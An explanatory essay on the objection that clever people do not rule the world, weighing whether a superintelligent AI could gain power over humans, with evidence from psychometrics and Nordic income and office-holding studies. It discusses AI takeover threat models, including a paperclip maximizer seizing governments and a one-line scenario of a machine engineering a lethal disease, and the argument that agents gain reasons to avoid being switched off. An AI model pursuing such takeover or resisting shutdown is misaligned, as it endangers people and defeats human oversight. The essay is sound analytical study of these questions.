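# The objection that smart people do not rule the world, and the replies to it

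## The objection and the claim it is aimed at

Some researchers and philosophers who study artificial intelligence (AI) think that a machine much more intelligent than people could take control of the world from humans. Part of their reasoning is that intelligence brings power, because humans are cleverer than other animals and decide what happens to them. Sceptics answer that this pattern does not hold among humans. Professors do not give orders to presidents, and most people with exceptional test scores lead fairly ordinary lives. If the cleverest people do not rule everyone else, the sceptics say, there is little reason to expect a machine to rule merely because it is cleverer still.

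In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) traces the objection to a conversation in which someone asked him what intelligence is. He called it the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel concedes the point and adds that Stalin would then be the most intelligent person who ever lived. He had in effect defined intelligence as power. The obvious fix is to narrow the definition to skill with abstract concepts and mental puzzles, but this weakens the link with power, because the most powerful people do not stand out for that skill. Patel suspects that extreme power correlates even less with that skill than with height. He gives no figures for this and observes only that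 "the physicists are not running the world."

Patel argues that power comes from authority and trust, which let one person get many others to work together. In Patel's view, Trump has power because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate and that government gives him authority, and his own intelligence has little to do with it. Patel thinks that games such as Go and Diplomacy, whose rules reward strategic reasoning and little else, have misled people about where power comes from.

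Patel does think that intelligence matters for groups. Citing the economist Garett Jones, he says that a person's IQ is only modestly related to their income, while a nation's average IQ is strongly related to how the nation fares, since smarter societies cooperate more, save more and can organise people to build semiconductors and space shuttles. His example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died poor and was buried in an unmarked pauper's grave, while Britain, which had a great many people like him, acquired an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink the world.

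Patel's position is narrower than the slogan about physicists suggests. He grants that an AI could seek power and that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. His doubt is about how companies now improve their systems. They train them on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and he thinks skill at those tasks is only weakly connected to power. The remark about Britain is only limited reassurance for people worried about AI, because the many principalities that Britain outcompeted did lose their power to a cleverer collective.

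Patel's two attempts at a definition match two things people call intelligence. *Academic ability* is skill at abstract reasoning and technical problems, roughly what IQ tests and university exams measure. *General competence* is all the mental abilities that help an agent (anything that acts towards goals, such as a person, a firm or a program) to reach its goals. These abilities include social skill, judgement and planning. General competence is not the same as success, since someone who inherits a throne gains power without becoming more competent.

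*Power* is the ability to make large things happen as one wishes, even when others resist. Much of it is *granted power*, such as office, legal ownership, trust or command, which depends on other people's recognition. A president has it as long as officials and soldiers keep treating presidential orders as valid.

A *superintelligence* is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all mental work. A program that outdid every mathematician but negotiated poorly would not qualify. Part of Patel's complaint is that people assume a machine that is superhuman in science and technology would also be superhuman at getting its way.

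A *threat model* is a step-by-step account of how AI could cause a particular harm, and threat models differ in how much power over people the AI needs. In *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* (the Chinese Communist Party), the political commentator Richard Hanania sketches a deliberately absurd one. A program whose only goal is to make paperclips arranges a romance for the governor of California, then takes control of the state, the federal government and finally the world. A reader replied with a much shorter scenario, in which the machine engineers a lethal contagious disease and a vaccine that blinds everyone who takes it. Doubts about whether clever people win elections count heavily against Hanania's scenario, which depends on gaining political power, and much less against the reader's.

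### The claim under attack

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known account of the worry in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), but he had stated its core earlier, in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (2006). He wrote there that a superintelligence "may become unstoppably powerful because of its intellectual superiority" and because of the technologies it could develop. The usual argument for this compares humans with other animals. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees and mice because humans are more intelligent, although chimpanzees are stronger and mice far more numerous. A machine could one day exceed human intelligence by as wide a gap, and so could control the fate of humans.

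Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime proponent of this conclusion, described the mechanism in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wrote that a person from 1517 who was shown the design of an air conditioner could not recognise it as a way of cooling a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. He argued that an opponent with much greater understanding similarly wins by actions that the weaker side cannot recognise as moves against it. Yudkowsky thinks the gap between a chimpanzee and a human is similar in kind but much larger. His example is awkward for this argument, though, because people in 2017 had much the same brains as people in 1517 and differed from them mainly in having five more centuries of accumulated knowledge.

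The claim does not require an all-powerful machine, only one powerful enough to prevail over human resistance. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, charged Bostrom with assuming that great intelligence brings "virtual omnipotence". MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) fairly replied that Bostrom never claims so much. Davis made a stronger point about the comparison with animals. He wrote that the growth in brain size that set humans apart came with a spectacular gain in power, but that a much larger growth earlier in animal evolution had no such effect. Bostrom expects the gap between a superintelligence and a human to be like the gap between a human and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

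### The objection in steps

The engineer François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, stated the objection most directly in the 2017 essay that Yudkowsky was answering. If the brain's machinery determined how well a person can solve problems, Chollet wrote, then people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and "would take over the world". They do neither, so he concluded, in a passage Yudkowsky quotes, that "exceptional intelligence does not, on its own, confer you with proportionally exceptional power".

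Chollet moves straight from what clever people do to what a clever machine could do, and that move needs a premise of its own. With the premise written in, the argument looks like this:

1. A machine's greater intelligence would by itself give it power over people only if greater intelligence reliably brings greater power in the range above human level.
2. Among people, greater intelligence does not reliably bring greater power. The most intelligent people seldom hold much power, and the most powerful people are seldom the most intelligent.
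3. Whatever breaks the link between intelligence and power among people would also break it for a machine more intelligent than any person.
4. Therefore a machine's greater intelligence would not by itself give it power over people.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it leaves open that an AI could gain power through something besides its intelligence, for instance because people put it in charge. Both sides more or less accept premise 1, since it only spells out the assumption behind the comparison with animals. Premise 2 is a matter of observation. Most of the dispute is over premise 3. Yudkowsky objected to it, writing that differences between humans set no bound on possible differences in intelligence "unless you import some further assumption".

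People who raise the objection mean at least four different things by it, and the differences show up in which premise they support.

The plainest version is that intelligence correlates weakly with power, meaning that the two go together only loosely across a group of people. This is the remark about physicists, and it supplies premise 2. Some writers who take the danger from AI seriously accept it. Cole Wyeth, in *Intelligence as privilege escalation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers it uncontroversial that the most politically powerful people are not the smartest. He adds that politicians may be smarter than they seem, because the mental side of charisma is not what people usually mean by intelligence. A weak correlation on its own gives no reason for premise 3, because it leaves open why the link is loose among people, and a machine might not share the cause.

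On another version, the cause is diminishing returns, with each further gain in intelligence adding less to what an agent can achieve. Hanania distinguishes two ways this can happen. A problem may be so easy that extra intelligence is wasted on it, as with understanding that five times five is twenty-five, or so hard that extra intelligence barely helps. Someone with an IQ of 120 will say more sensible things than someone with an IQ of 80 about how the United States could bring democracy to China, but Hanania is not sure that an IQ of 160 would add anything further. He suspects that most problems are of one kind or the other, and that people overrate intelligence because they are obsessed with the narrow range of things that some humans can do and others cannot. If he is right, the limit comes from the problems themselves and would apply to machines too, which gives premise 3 real support.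 Hanania describes his confidence in the argument as pretty low.

Those who stress that power is granted by others reach premise 3 in another way. They argue that an agent's cleverness makes little difference if other people must recognise its authority or carry out its wishes, because those people then make the decision. Patel's account of Trump is one example, and Adam Elkus's essay *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (*The New Atlantis*, summer 2023) is another. Elkus borrows the word "friction" from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz to describe how the world, and above all other people, resist a plan. His example is Putin's invasion of Ukraine. Putin already had dictatorial power, but he depended on informants, spies and officers who passed up the chain what he wanted to hear, and he went to war with badly wrong beliefs about whether Ukrainians would fight. A machine without a body would depend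 on people even more than Putin did. Elkus says that such considerations do not decisively refute AI takeover scenarios, but he objects that only the humans in those scenarios meet with friction.

The remaining version of the objection is that clever people often do not want power. In *Superintelligence*, a talk given in Zagreb, the programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski (2016) remembers a roommate who was the smartest person he ever met and spent his days smoking cannabis and playing World of Warcraft. Cegłowski argues that we cannot assume an intelligent agent will want to improve itself, let alone conquer the galaxy. This too supports premise 3, on the grounds that if intelligence does not make people ambitious, there is no reason to expect it to make machines ambitious.

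This version fits poorly with the others, however. If brilliant people hold so little power because they aren't interested in it, their obscurity is almost no evidence of what intelligence could win for somebody who tried. A sceptic who has used the roommate to illustrate lack of interest therefore cannot also use him as evidence that returns to intelligence diminish. The four versions do not simply add up to a stronger case, so it matters which one a particular sceptic means.

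### Where the objection came from, and the answers to it

Davis's review of Bostrom's book is an early printed source for the objection. His draft is dated 23 October 2014, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the review in March 2015. Among the flaws he lists is the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large increase in power. This is the general form of the objection, without the appeal to clever people who lack influence. Cegłowski made that appeal on 29 October 2016, when he said that Stephen Hawking, despite his advantage in intelligence, could not have got an unwilling cat into a carrier, and that an AI on a server would likewise have to talk others into doing what it wanted. He also argued that intelligence belongs to a whole civilisation as much as to single minds, since Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make a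 microchip if they were left on a desert island.

Two essays followed in 2017. Kelly (2017) published *The AI Cargo Cult* in *WIRED* on 25 April. He used the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back, and argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. The essay Chollet lists as "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion" came out on 27 November, and Yudkowsky replied to it nine days later. In June 2021 the writer Venkatesh Rao (2021), in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, criticised the people in the debate, saying that clever people overestimate the cosmic importance of cleverness. Hanania, who credits Kelly with much of his scepticism, wrote after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Patel's essay appeared on 16 May 2026, and within weeks Boing Boing's *Is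 the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended Cegłowski's talk to new readers.

Davis, Cegłowski and Kelly were disputing forecasts about machines that nobody had built. By 2026 the economist Noah Smith could write in his newsletter Noahpinion that AI had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years, while most people went on driving to work and collecting a paycheck much as before. Sceptics could now cite evidence about machines as well as professors. This evidence is weak so far because it covers a short period and Smith himself expects large effects to come.

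Defenders of the claim have replied in several ways. One of Patel's readers objected that power also depends on charisma, desire for power and tolerance of risk, so intelligence can contribute strongly to it even if the most powerful person is not the most intelligent. Yudkowsky replied to Chollet that all humans are nearly alike compared with the range of possible minds, so we can infer little about a much larger gap from the small differences between them. A reader of the Patel essay on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a single AI model can run as thousands of cooperating copies, which makes a whole community the better comparison. Bostrom and others answer the idle roommate example by arguing that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. One answer to the argument from authority is that people can grant authority to machines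 as well as to presidents. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares concede that nerds do not run the world. They say they meant the quality that "separates humans from mice", which includes charisma as much as book learning, rather than the one that separates nerds from jocks.

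## Whether the objection uses too narrow an idea of intelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nerds do not run the world, but this barely weakens their argument, because they never used "intelligence" to mean the quality that nerds have more of. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they trace part of the confusion to Hollywood, where the "smart one" is a history buff or a brilliant inventor who lacks charm or common sense. Their idea of intelligence is what separates humans from mice, which includes an orator's ability to move a crowd to tears as well as the engineering that put people on the moon. They count charisma as part of intelligence because it also comes from the brain.

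If intelligence means general competence, the remark about physicists does not count against the claim that intelligence brings power, because the remark compares people by academic ability. A physicist who could not persuade a department to make a minor change does not have great general competence, so their lack of power is not a counterexample.

If charisma comes from the brain and not the kidneys, a machine could presumably have it too. But a machine that excels at engineering need not be charismatic, because two abilities can both depend on the brain and still be separable. A stroke, for example, can take away someone's speech and leave their sense of direction intact. Some of what makes people influential also lies outside the brain. Vinding (2017), in *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”*, gives good looks and an attractive voice as examples, and leaves open whether Putin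 and Trump rose mainly through their brains. He prefers to drop the word "intelligence" here and say that people reach their goals with many tools, of which the brain is necessary but far from sufficient.

### The circularity charge

Patel's remark about Stalin illustrates a problem with the wider meaning. If we judge people's intelligence by what they have achieved, "intelligence brings power" is true whatever happens, at least among those who want power, so we can't use it to predict anything. Nobody could tell whether a new AI model was intelligent in this sense until it had either taken power or failed to.

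A defender of the claim therefore faces a dilemma. If intelligence means academic ability, the claim is informative, but the evidence for it from human society is weak. If intelligence means success at reaching goals, professors and physicists are no longer evidence against the claim, but nothing else could be either. The worst response is to switch between the two meanings, using the wide one to answer the sceptic and then citing an AI system's results in mathematics and coding as a sign that a powerful machine is near.

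The economist Robin Hanson made a similar criticism in his post "The Betterness Explosion" (21 June 2011, according to Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*). A reader commenting on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, quotes him as writing that a comprehensive theory of intelligence is "pretty much" a comprehensive theory of betterness, and that theories of betterness are unlikely to add great power. The reader found the comparison ridiculous, arguing that no single mechanism makes both a better cup of tea and a better car, while the same mechanisms may underlie all intelligent behaviour, and an engineer could improve them.

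The reader's reply suggests a way out of the dilemma, whether or not such mechanisms exist. Doctors can measure how much oxygen a runner's body takes up without counting medals, so it is a real discovery that runners with high values tend to win. Competence likewise needs a measure that somebody could take before knowing who ended up in charge.

### Measuring competence without counting power

Part of what Stalin achieved had little to do with his mind. *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence*, an online post, gives the example of a person who loses their legs. They can achieve far fewer goals afterwards, yet it would be odd to call them less intelligent. Similarly, the ruling party and secret police let Stalin do much more without making him more intelligent, and his successors inherited them. How he came to control them is better evidence about his abilities than what he achieved with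 them.

*Defining Intelligence*, a paper that looks for one definition to cover people and machines, includes this sort of restriction. It defines intelligence as the maximal capacity to complete novel goals successfully, through perception and thought in a person or through computation in a machine. "Maximal" sets aside how hard someone tries, so Cegłowski's idle roommate may still be very intelligent. "Novel" excludes goals that someone reaches only through years of practice.

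A definition of intelligence still needs a way to measure it. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the work of intelligence into prediction (anticipating what will happen) and steering (bringing about a chosen outcome). Prediction is easier to score. Suppose a forecaster believes there is an 80 per cent chance of a blue sky. If she earns as many points as the probability she gave to whatever happened, she does better by exaggerating. Claiming certainty earns her 0.8 points on average, while the honest answer earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) If she earns the logarithm of that probability instead, the honest answer has the highest average score, about −0.50. An answer of 90 per cent averages about −0.54, and a claim of certainty brings an infinite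 penalty the first time it is wrong.

The forecaster's rank does not affect this score, which depends on how well the forecasts match the actual weather. The supplement's example of a strong predictor is the stock market, which forecasts short-term share prices better than almost any individual but has no authority over anyone. Since something can be good at prediction without having power, the claim that skill at prediction leads to power is not true by definition.

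Steering is harder to score because one must first know the goal. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine Alice, who likes pepperoni on her pizza and hates pineapple, and Bob, whose tastes are the reverse. If each ends up with a pineapple pizza, Bob has steered well and Alice has not. They connect this with a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, according to which, roughly, an agent who pursues its goals without waste acts as if it had probabilities for events and a scale of preference over outcomes. Evidence can show that the probabilities are wrong, but nothing comparable can correct the preferences. Someone without power may therefore have steered well towards a quiet life. Defenders can easily excuse every powerless genius this way, but the excuse is as empty as the Stalin definition unless somebody specifies the goal beforehand.

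An examiner can avoid this problem by giving several people or programs the same goal, resources and opponents, and recording how far each one gets. The task might be to bargain with a stranger over a fixed sum, or to run a small simulated business, as researchers now have AI systems do. Whether the high scorers go on to acquire power is then a separate question, and they might not.

Which tasks belong in the set is still an open question. A set of puzzles would measure academic ability again, while a set that includes winning a real leadership contest would come close to measuring power. No fact about the world determines how much weight bargaining should get relative to geometry. Vinding compares single measures of intelligence to a country's GDP, which predicts a great deal although it is the product of countless different things. The comparison seems about right for general competence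 too. A competence score can be useful without corresponding to any single thing inside the agent.

### Efficiency relative to another agent

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe great intelligence by comparing two agents directly, without a list of tasks. Their example in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* is Magnus Carlsen, a former world chess champion. When Carlsen makes a move that looks bad to an ordinary player, she looks at the board again to find out what she missed. They call Carlsen *efficient relative to* her at chess. A player who was only somewhat better than she is would not be efficient relative to her, because he would still make blunders that she could correctly recognise. Carlsen is not efficient relative to Stockfish, a chess program that beats him.

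Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of ideas about AI safety, gives the fullest definitions. Alice is epistemically efficient relative to Bob in some domain if Bob cannot predict which way her estimates will be wrong. She is instrumentally efficient relative to him if, by her own preferences, her strategy always does at least as well as the best one he can think of.

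Neither definition requires perfection. A superintelligence would not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but a person would have no good reason to predict that its estimate would be 10 per cent too low, because the machine could use the same reasoning to correct the error. Economists take a similar view of share prices, which are often wrong, though an ordinary investor cannot tell whether they are too high or too low.

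These definitions do avoid circularity, because they can be tested without knowing what Alice owns or commands. Bob writes down in advance where Alice will go wrong and what she should do instead, and the test is whether his version does better. Stalin would have failed this test in June 1941, when he dismissed repeated warnings that Germany was about to invade, though he was already one of the most powerful people alive.

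An efficient agent can also lose, because in a hopeless position even the best move only delays defeat. So whether an efficient machine would get its way depends on what it starts with. In chess, Carlsen could give up a rook at the start and still beat most people, and he could give up more pieces against weaker opponents. Players can find out by playing how much material a given advantage in skill makes up for. Nobody knows how much skill could make up for in politics or war, where a machine would start without offices, soldiers or legal rights. Much of the disagreement between sceptics and defenders comes from different guesses about this.

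The idea has little support outside games. Arbital's entry concedes that no instrumentally efficient agents are known beyond very limited domains. Companies are not efficient, since their share prices often jump when they dismiss a chief executive or abandon a policy that traders had recognised as a mistake for years. Large stock markets come close to epistemic efficiency, but they do not choose between plans. Nobody can pay a market $100 million to design a nuclear plant and be confident that no engineer could improve the design.

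Chess suits the idea unusually well because the rules fix the legal moves and the aim, both players see the whole board, and thousands of finished games show who is stronger. When a government does something that looks foolish, it may be foolish, or an outside critic may have misunderstood its aim or lack information it has. Often no later result shows which is true.

Commenters on the entry also dispute how much depends on efficiency. One argues that almost nothing of interest changes when a machine becomes smarter than people in every way, so a machine could be valuable or dangerous while still making errors that people can see. A defender of the idea grants that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs. Another commenter offers a short proof that any superintelligence must be efficient at everything. It would correct any bias it knew about, and it would be better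 than people at finding its own errors, so no person could find one it had missed. But the second premise already assumes that the machine is better than people at judging errors in every domain, including reading voters and generals, which a sceptic doubts.

### Whether the abilities go together

General competence is a set of abilities, and whether they occur together is an empirical question. Among people they do, to some extent. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when one tests vocabulary and the other involves finding the next shape in a series. Psychologists measure how closely two traits go together in a group with a correlation, *r*, which ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. The typical correlation between such tests is about 0.30 to 0.50, according to *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered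 Intelligences?* (Bryan and Mayer, 2021).

Statisticians can summarise this overlap in a single quantity, the general factor or *g*. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that *g* usually accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in test scores. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* found a figure of 40 per cent among volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The rest reflects narrower abilities, such as verbal and spatial skill, and the peculiarities of each test.

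Researchers still disagree about what produces *g*. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that two quite different sets of tests rank people in much the same order, so *g* does not depend on one examiner's choice of questions. But *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes a rival account in which any two tests draw on some of the same basic processes, so their scores would correlate even if no general ability existed.

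Whatever *g* turns out to be, Yudkowsky and Soares cannot simply rely on the evidence for it, because *g* describes differences between members of one species and does not explain what separates humans from mice. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports a similar factor, which ranks pigeons against other pigeons.

Social skill overlaps with other mental abilities much less than the parts of an IQ test overlap with one another. Bryan and Mayer pooled 87 studies with 24,627 participants, using only tests with right and wrong answers, such as choosing the word that fits the expression in a photograph cropped to the eyes. After a correction for the unreliability of the tests, abilities that concern things, such as numbers, shapes and abstract patterns, correlated with each other at 0.74. Abilities that concern people, meaning social and emotional understanding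 and the understanding of personality, correlated with each other at 0.43. The two groups correlated with each other at only 0.29, with a margin of error from 0.24 to 0.34.

Scores in technical and social reasoning share about 8 per cent of their variation, which is the square of the correlation between them. If scores follow a bell curve, someone at the 98th percentile in technical reasoning would on average be near the 72nd in social reasoning. The awkward genius of films is therefore not typical. Technically gifted people are on average a little better than others at understanding people, though their advantage is much smaller than in technical reasoning.

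*Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, a review, cites another meta-analysis with similar results. In it, emotional intelligence correlated at 0.33 with general intelligence, 0.26 with verbal intelligence and 0.27 with nonverbal intelligence. The review is unclear about whether participants took a test of emotional intelligence or described themselves.

These numbers could be too low. Most of the samples that Bryan and Mayer pooled consisted of college students, who have already been selected for academic ability, and when a trait varies little within a group (*restricted range*), the data can hide how much it matters across a wider range. The tests of social ability are also rather poor. Tests labeled "social intelligence" correlated at only 0.23 with tests of emotional intelligence, no better than the link between social and technical ability. They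 also measure whether someone understands other people but not whether that person can move them, as an orator must.

Some of what a politician needs barely correlates with test scores. Völker (2020), in *An Examination of Ability Emotional Intelligence*, tested 188 students and found that recognising, understanding and managing emotions correlated mainly with vocabulary, verbal fluency and general knowledge. Regulating emotion correlated least with the other abilities.

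Personality is also mostly separate from intelligence. *Is There a "Gifted Personality"?* cites meta-analyses in which intelligence correlates at 0.25 to 0.33 with openness to experience and at −0.10 to −0.15 with neuroticism, a tendency to anxiety and low mood. *The Relationship Between Intelligence and Personality Traits Differentiated by Gender* adds that earlier studies found no consistent link with extraversion and no significant one with conscientiousness or agreeableness. If winning power takes sociability and persistence as well as intelligence, the best physicists will seldom have all three, and their lack of power is weak evidence about what an agent with all three could do.

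We can't assume that any of these correlations holds for machines. People who do well on one test may do well on another because they had a healthy childhood or a good school, and a program has neither. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI is likely to combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others, and that even in its strong domains it is likely to make errors that few people would make.

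Yudkowsky and Soares give one reason to expect training on technical tasks to improve some other abilities too. Good prediction takes planning, since a system that works out how the physical world behaves may have to design experiments and change course when its equipment proves inadequate. This argument applies more to planning than to charm, and it does not show how much planning ability carries over from laboratory work to politics. Even if intelligence is redefined, evidence is still needed on whether training a system mainly on technical tasks also makes it better at judging people, persuading them and pursuing long plans against opposition, and if so, how far those abilities lag behind its mathematics.

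## What studies of income, office and leadership show about intelligence and power

For decades, Sweden, Finland and Norway gave young men an intelligence test around the time of conscription, and government registers record what the same men earned about twenty years later. These records are unusually good evidence on whether clever people get ahead, because the men were tested at about 18, before anyone knew who would succeed. This avoids the circular reasoning of calling Stalin a genius because he gained power. However, the tests mostly measure academic ability, since they consist of verbal, arithmetical and visual problems.

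These studies, and similar ones from the United States, bear on the sceptics' premise that greater intelligence does not reliably bring greater power. The premise is false if it means that intelligence makes no difference, because clever people do better than others on average in nearly every study. But most clever people in the same studies never become rich or powerful, which is enough to support the remark about physicists.

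Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, listed the sceptics' evidence in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She wrote that someone with an IQ of 130 can expect to earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ, that elected politicians as a group are only slightly smarter than average, and that Mensa, a society for people with very high test scores, is not a major force in the world.

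### Income and wealth

Grace's income figure matches one from the economist Jay Zagorsky. His *Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich?* (2007) used a survey that has interviewed the same group of Americans repeatedly since 1979. The 7,403 participants had taken the Armed Forces Qualification Test, a general aptitude test, and in 2004 they reported their income, wealth and money troubles. Ohio State University's press release for the study, *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007), reports that each additional IQ point was associated with $202 to $616 more income a year. Multiplying by the 30 points between 100 and 130 gives Grace's range.

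The abstract of Zagorsky's paper gives the lower figure as $234, which would raise the bottom of the range to about $7,000. These amounts are in 2004 dollars, and American prices had risen by about half by the time Grace wrote. Even so, the difference is the size of the raise that comes with a good promotion. *Smart and rich?*, a Macmillan textbook figure that plots the data, gives the correlation between IQ and income in this sample as 0.30. Differences in IQ therefore account for about 9 per cent of the variation in income.

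Zagorsky found no strong relationship between IQ and wealth. Scientific American reported that people with an IQ of about 105 had a higher average net worth than people with an IQ of about 110. Money troubles followed no simple pattern. The share of people who had reached the limit on a credit card was 7.7 per cent among those with an IQ of 75 or less, rose to 12.1 per cent at an IQ of 90, fell to 5.4 per cent at 115 and then rose again. Among those with an IQ above 125, 11 per cent occasionally missed payments. Zagorsky suggested that clever people may save less of what they earn, but he could not determine from his data whether this was true.

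Wealth is a better measure of power than salary, because the owner of a company can give orders to everyone in it. But we can learn little about wealth on that scale from Zagorsky's data, because a random sample of 7,403 Americans would include only about seven people from the richest thousandth. He also estimated the effect of IQ while holding other factors constant. If a higher IQ helps people get more schooling, and schooling raises their income, then comparing people with equal schooling leaves out part of the effect of intelligence.

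A much larger study, *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023), covered 59,387 Swedish men who had taken the army's compulsory test in 1971–1977 and 1980–1999 (figures from Big Think). It examined how clever high earners are, rather than how much clever men earn. Ability rose strongly with wages over most of the range, but above about €60,000 a year it levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. That is an IQ of 115, which about one person in six reaches. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them.

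The pattern for the prestige of men's jobs was similar but weaker. Accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament differ in prestige, but these differences were unrelated to cognitive ability (Linköping University, 2023). This is some of the best evidence for diminishing returns to intelligence, since it suggests that above a certain level, greater intelligence no longer separates the successful from the very successful.

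Keuschnigg and his co-authors had expected the plateau because they think family connections and luck matter most near the top. University of Amsterdam (2023) quotes the same explanation in its announcement of the study. Part of the reasoning comes from a 2012 simulation by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, which Oikofuge explains in *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, a blog post about the paper. Denrell and Liu gave simulated agents different levels of skill and ran repeated trials in which each success made the next more likely. When this effect was strong, the agents with the most successes were on average less skilled than agents who did only fairly well. Highly skilled agents were rare, and moderately skilled agents who had early luck outnumbered them at the top.

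The Swedish curve resembles the curve from the simulation, but the resemblance does not show that luck caused it. The pattern may not hold for top earners in general, because other researchers did not find it in neighbouring countries.

Within weeks of the Swedish paper, the economist Marko Terviö repeated the analysis with Finnish records in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023). He had test scores for 476,000 of the 591,000 native-born men with birth years from 1962 to 1979. His main analysis used those old enough to have earnings for every year from age 35 to 45, as in the Swedish study. The Finnish and Swedish curves look very much alike for the lower nine-tenths of earners, but in the top tenth the Swedish curve goes flat and the Finnish curve gets steeper.

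The average man in the top 1 per cent of Finnish earners was at the 80th percentile of the cognitive test. Men at the 90th percentile of earnings averaged 12 percentiles lower, and men at the 80th averaged 8 lower still. Scores also varied less among the highest earners. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of ability was about 1.5 standard deviations in the lower half of earners and 0.9 at the top.

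Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Terviö then extended the comparison to Norway in the *European Sociological Review*, which had published the Swedish study. They had data on more than 350,000 men in each country. They report in their abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), that the top 1 per cent of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than median earners in both countries. Some men with high scores earned very little, but almost none of the men with the lowest scores reached the top.

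Nobody has explained why Sweden differs, though Terviö offered some guesses. The richest men may report part of their earnings as income from capital, which the two countries may count differently. Young Swedes who later did very well may also have put less effort into the test. Swedish men took it before their service began, so the data include men who never served, while Finns took it in their first weeks in the army. But about 85 per cent of Finland's top earners had served, so the missing men could not easily have produced the steep curve.

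Persistent Ruminator's *IQ & Income*, a blog post, suggests that high ability begins to pay off at the top only between the tenth and twentieth years of a career. This does not seem to explain the difference, since Terviö says that the Swedish study, like the other, used men's earnings at ages 35 to 45.

The two sides of this dispute disagree less than the titles of their papers imply. Both found that top earners average roughly one standard deviation above the middle of the population in intelligence, which is clever but far from genius. The economist Tyler Cowen, who writes the Marginal Revolution blog, took the Finnish and Norwegian result as support for his view that the very top performers in almost any field are extremely smart. Many of them may be, but an average at the 80th percentile is consistent with a great many top earners who are not.

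The claim about AI concerns the effect of extra intelligence, so sceptics and defenders should both care more about how much extra intelligence raises people's earnings than about how clever the rich are. Terviö also sorted the Finns by test score and found that average earnings rose with ability all the way up. Men in the top 1 per cent of scorers were among the best-paid 1 per cent of all Finnish wage earners in 11 per cent of the years he observed. The advantage of a high score is somewhat less than elevenfold, since men in mid-career are more likely than other workers to be in the best-paid group anyway. It is still large, but in most of those years the top scorers were not among the best-paid 1 per cent.

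Ability seems to matter still more for invention. Terviö cites a study by Philippe Aghion and colleagues that linked the Finnish scores to patents. About 7 per cent of men with the highest score on the visual puzzles became inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of men below the median. This matters for threat models in which a machine gains power by developing technology. However, inventing something and profiting from it are different abilities. The inventor Richard Trevithick, for example, was buried in a pauper's grave.

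### Politicians, executives and managers

High earners do not necessarily have much power over anyone. A heart surgeon may earn more than a mayor, but the mayor decides where the roads go. Swedish researchers have therefore also looked up the test scores of people in office.

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) compares everyone who served as a municipal politician or national legislator in Sweden with the rest of the population on competence and social background. An earlier draft (Dal Bó and colleagues, 2016) reports that politicians are on average significantly smarter and better leaders than the population. The leadership score comes from an interview with a psychologist during the army's assessment. The advantage remained after the researchers accounted for family background, and politicians came from rich and poor families in fairly even proportions.

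This goes against the popular idea that politics attracts mediocre people, but it is compatible with Grace's remark about a slightly shifted curve. A statistically significant difference between a group and the population can still be small. The Swedish parties seem to have chosen candidates who were above average in several ways, but nothing suggests that they picked the cleverest people in the country.

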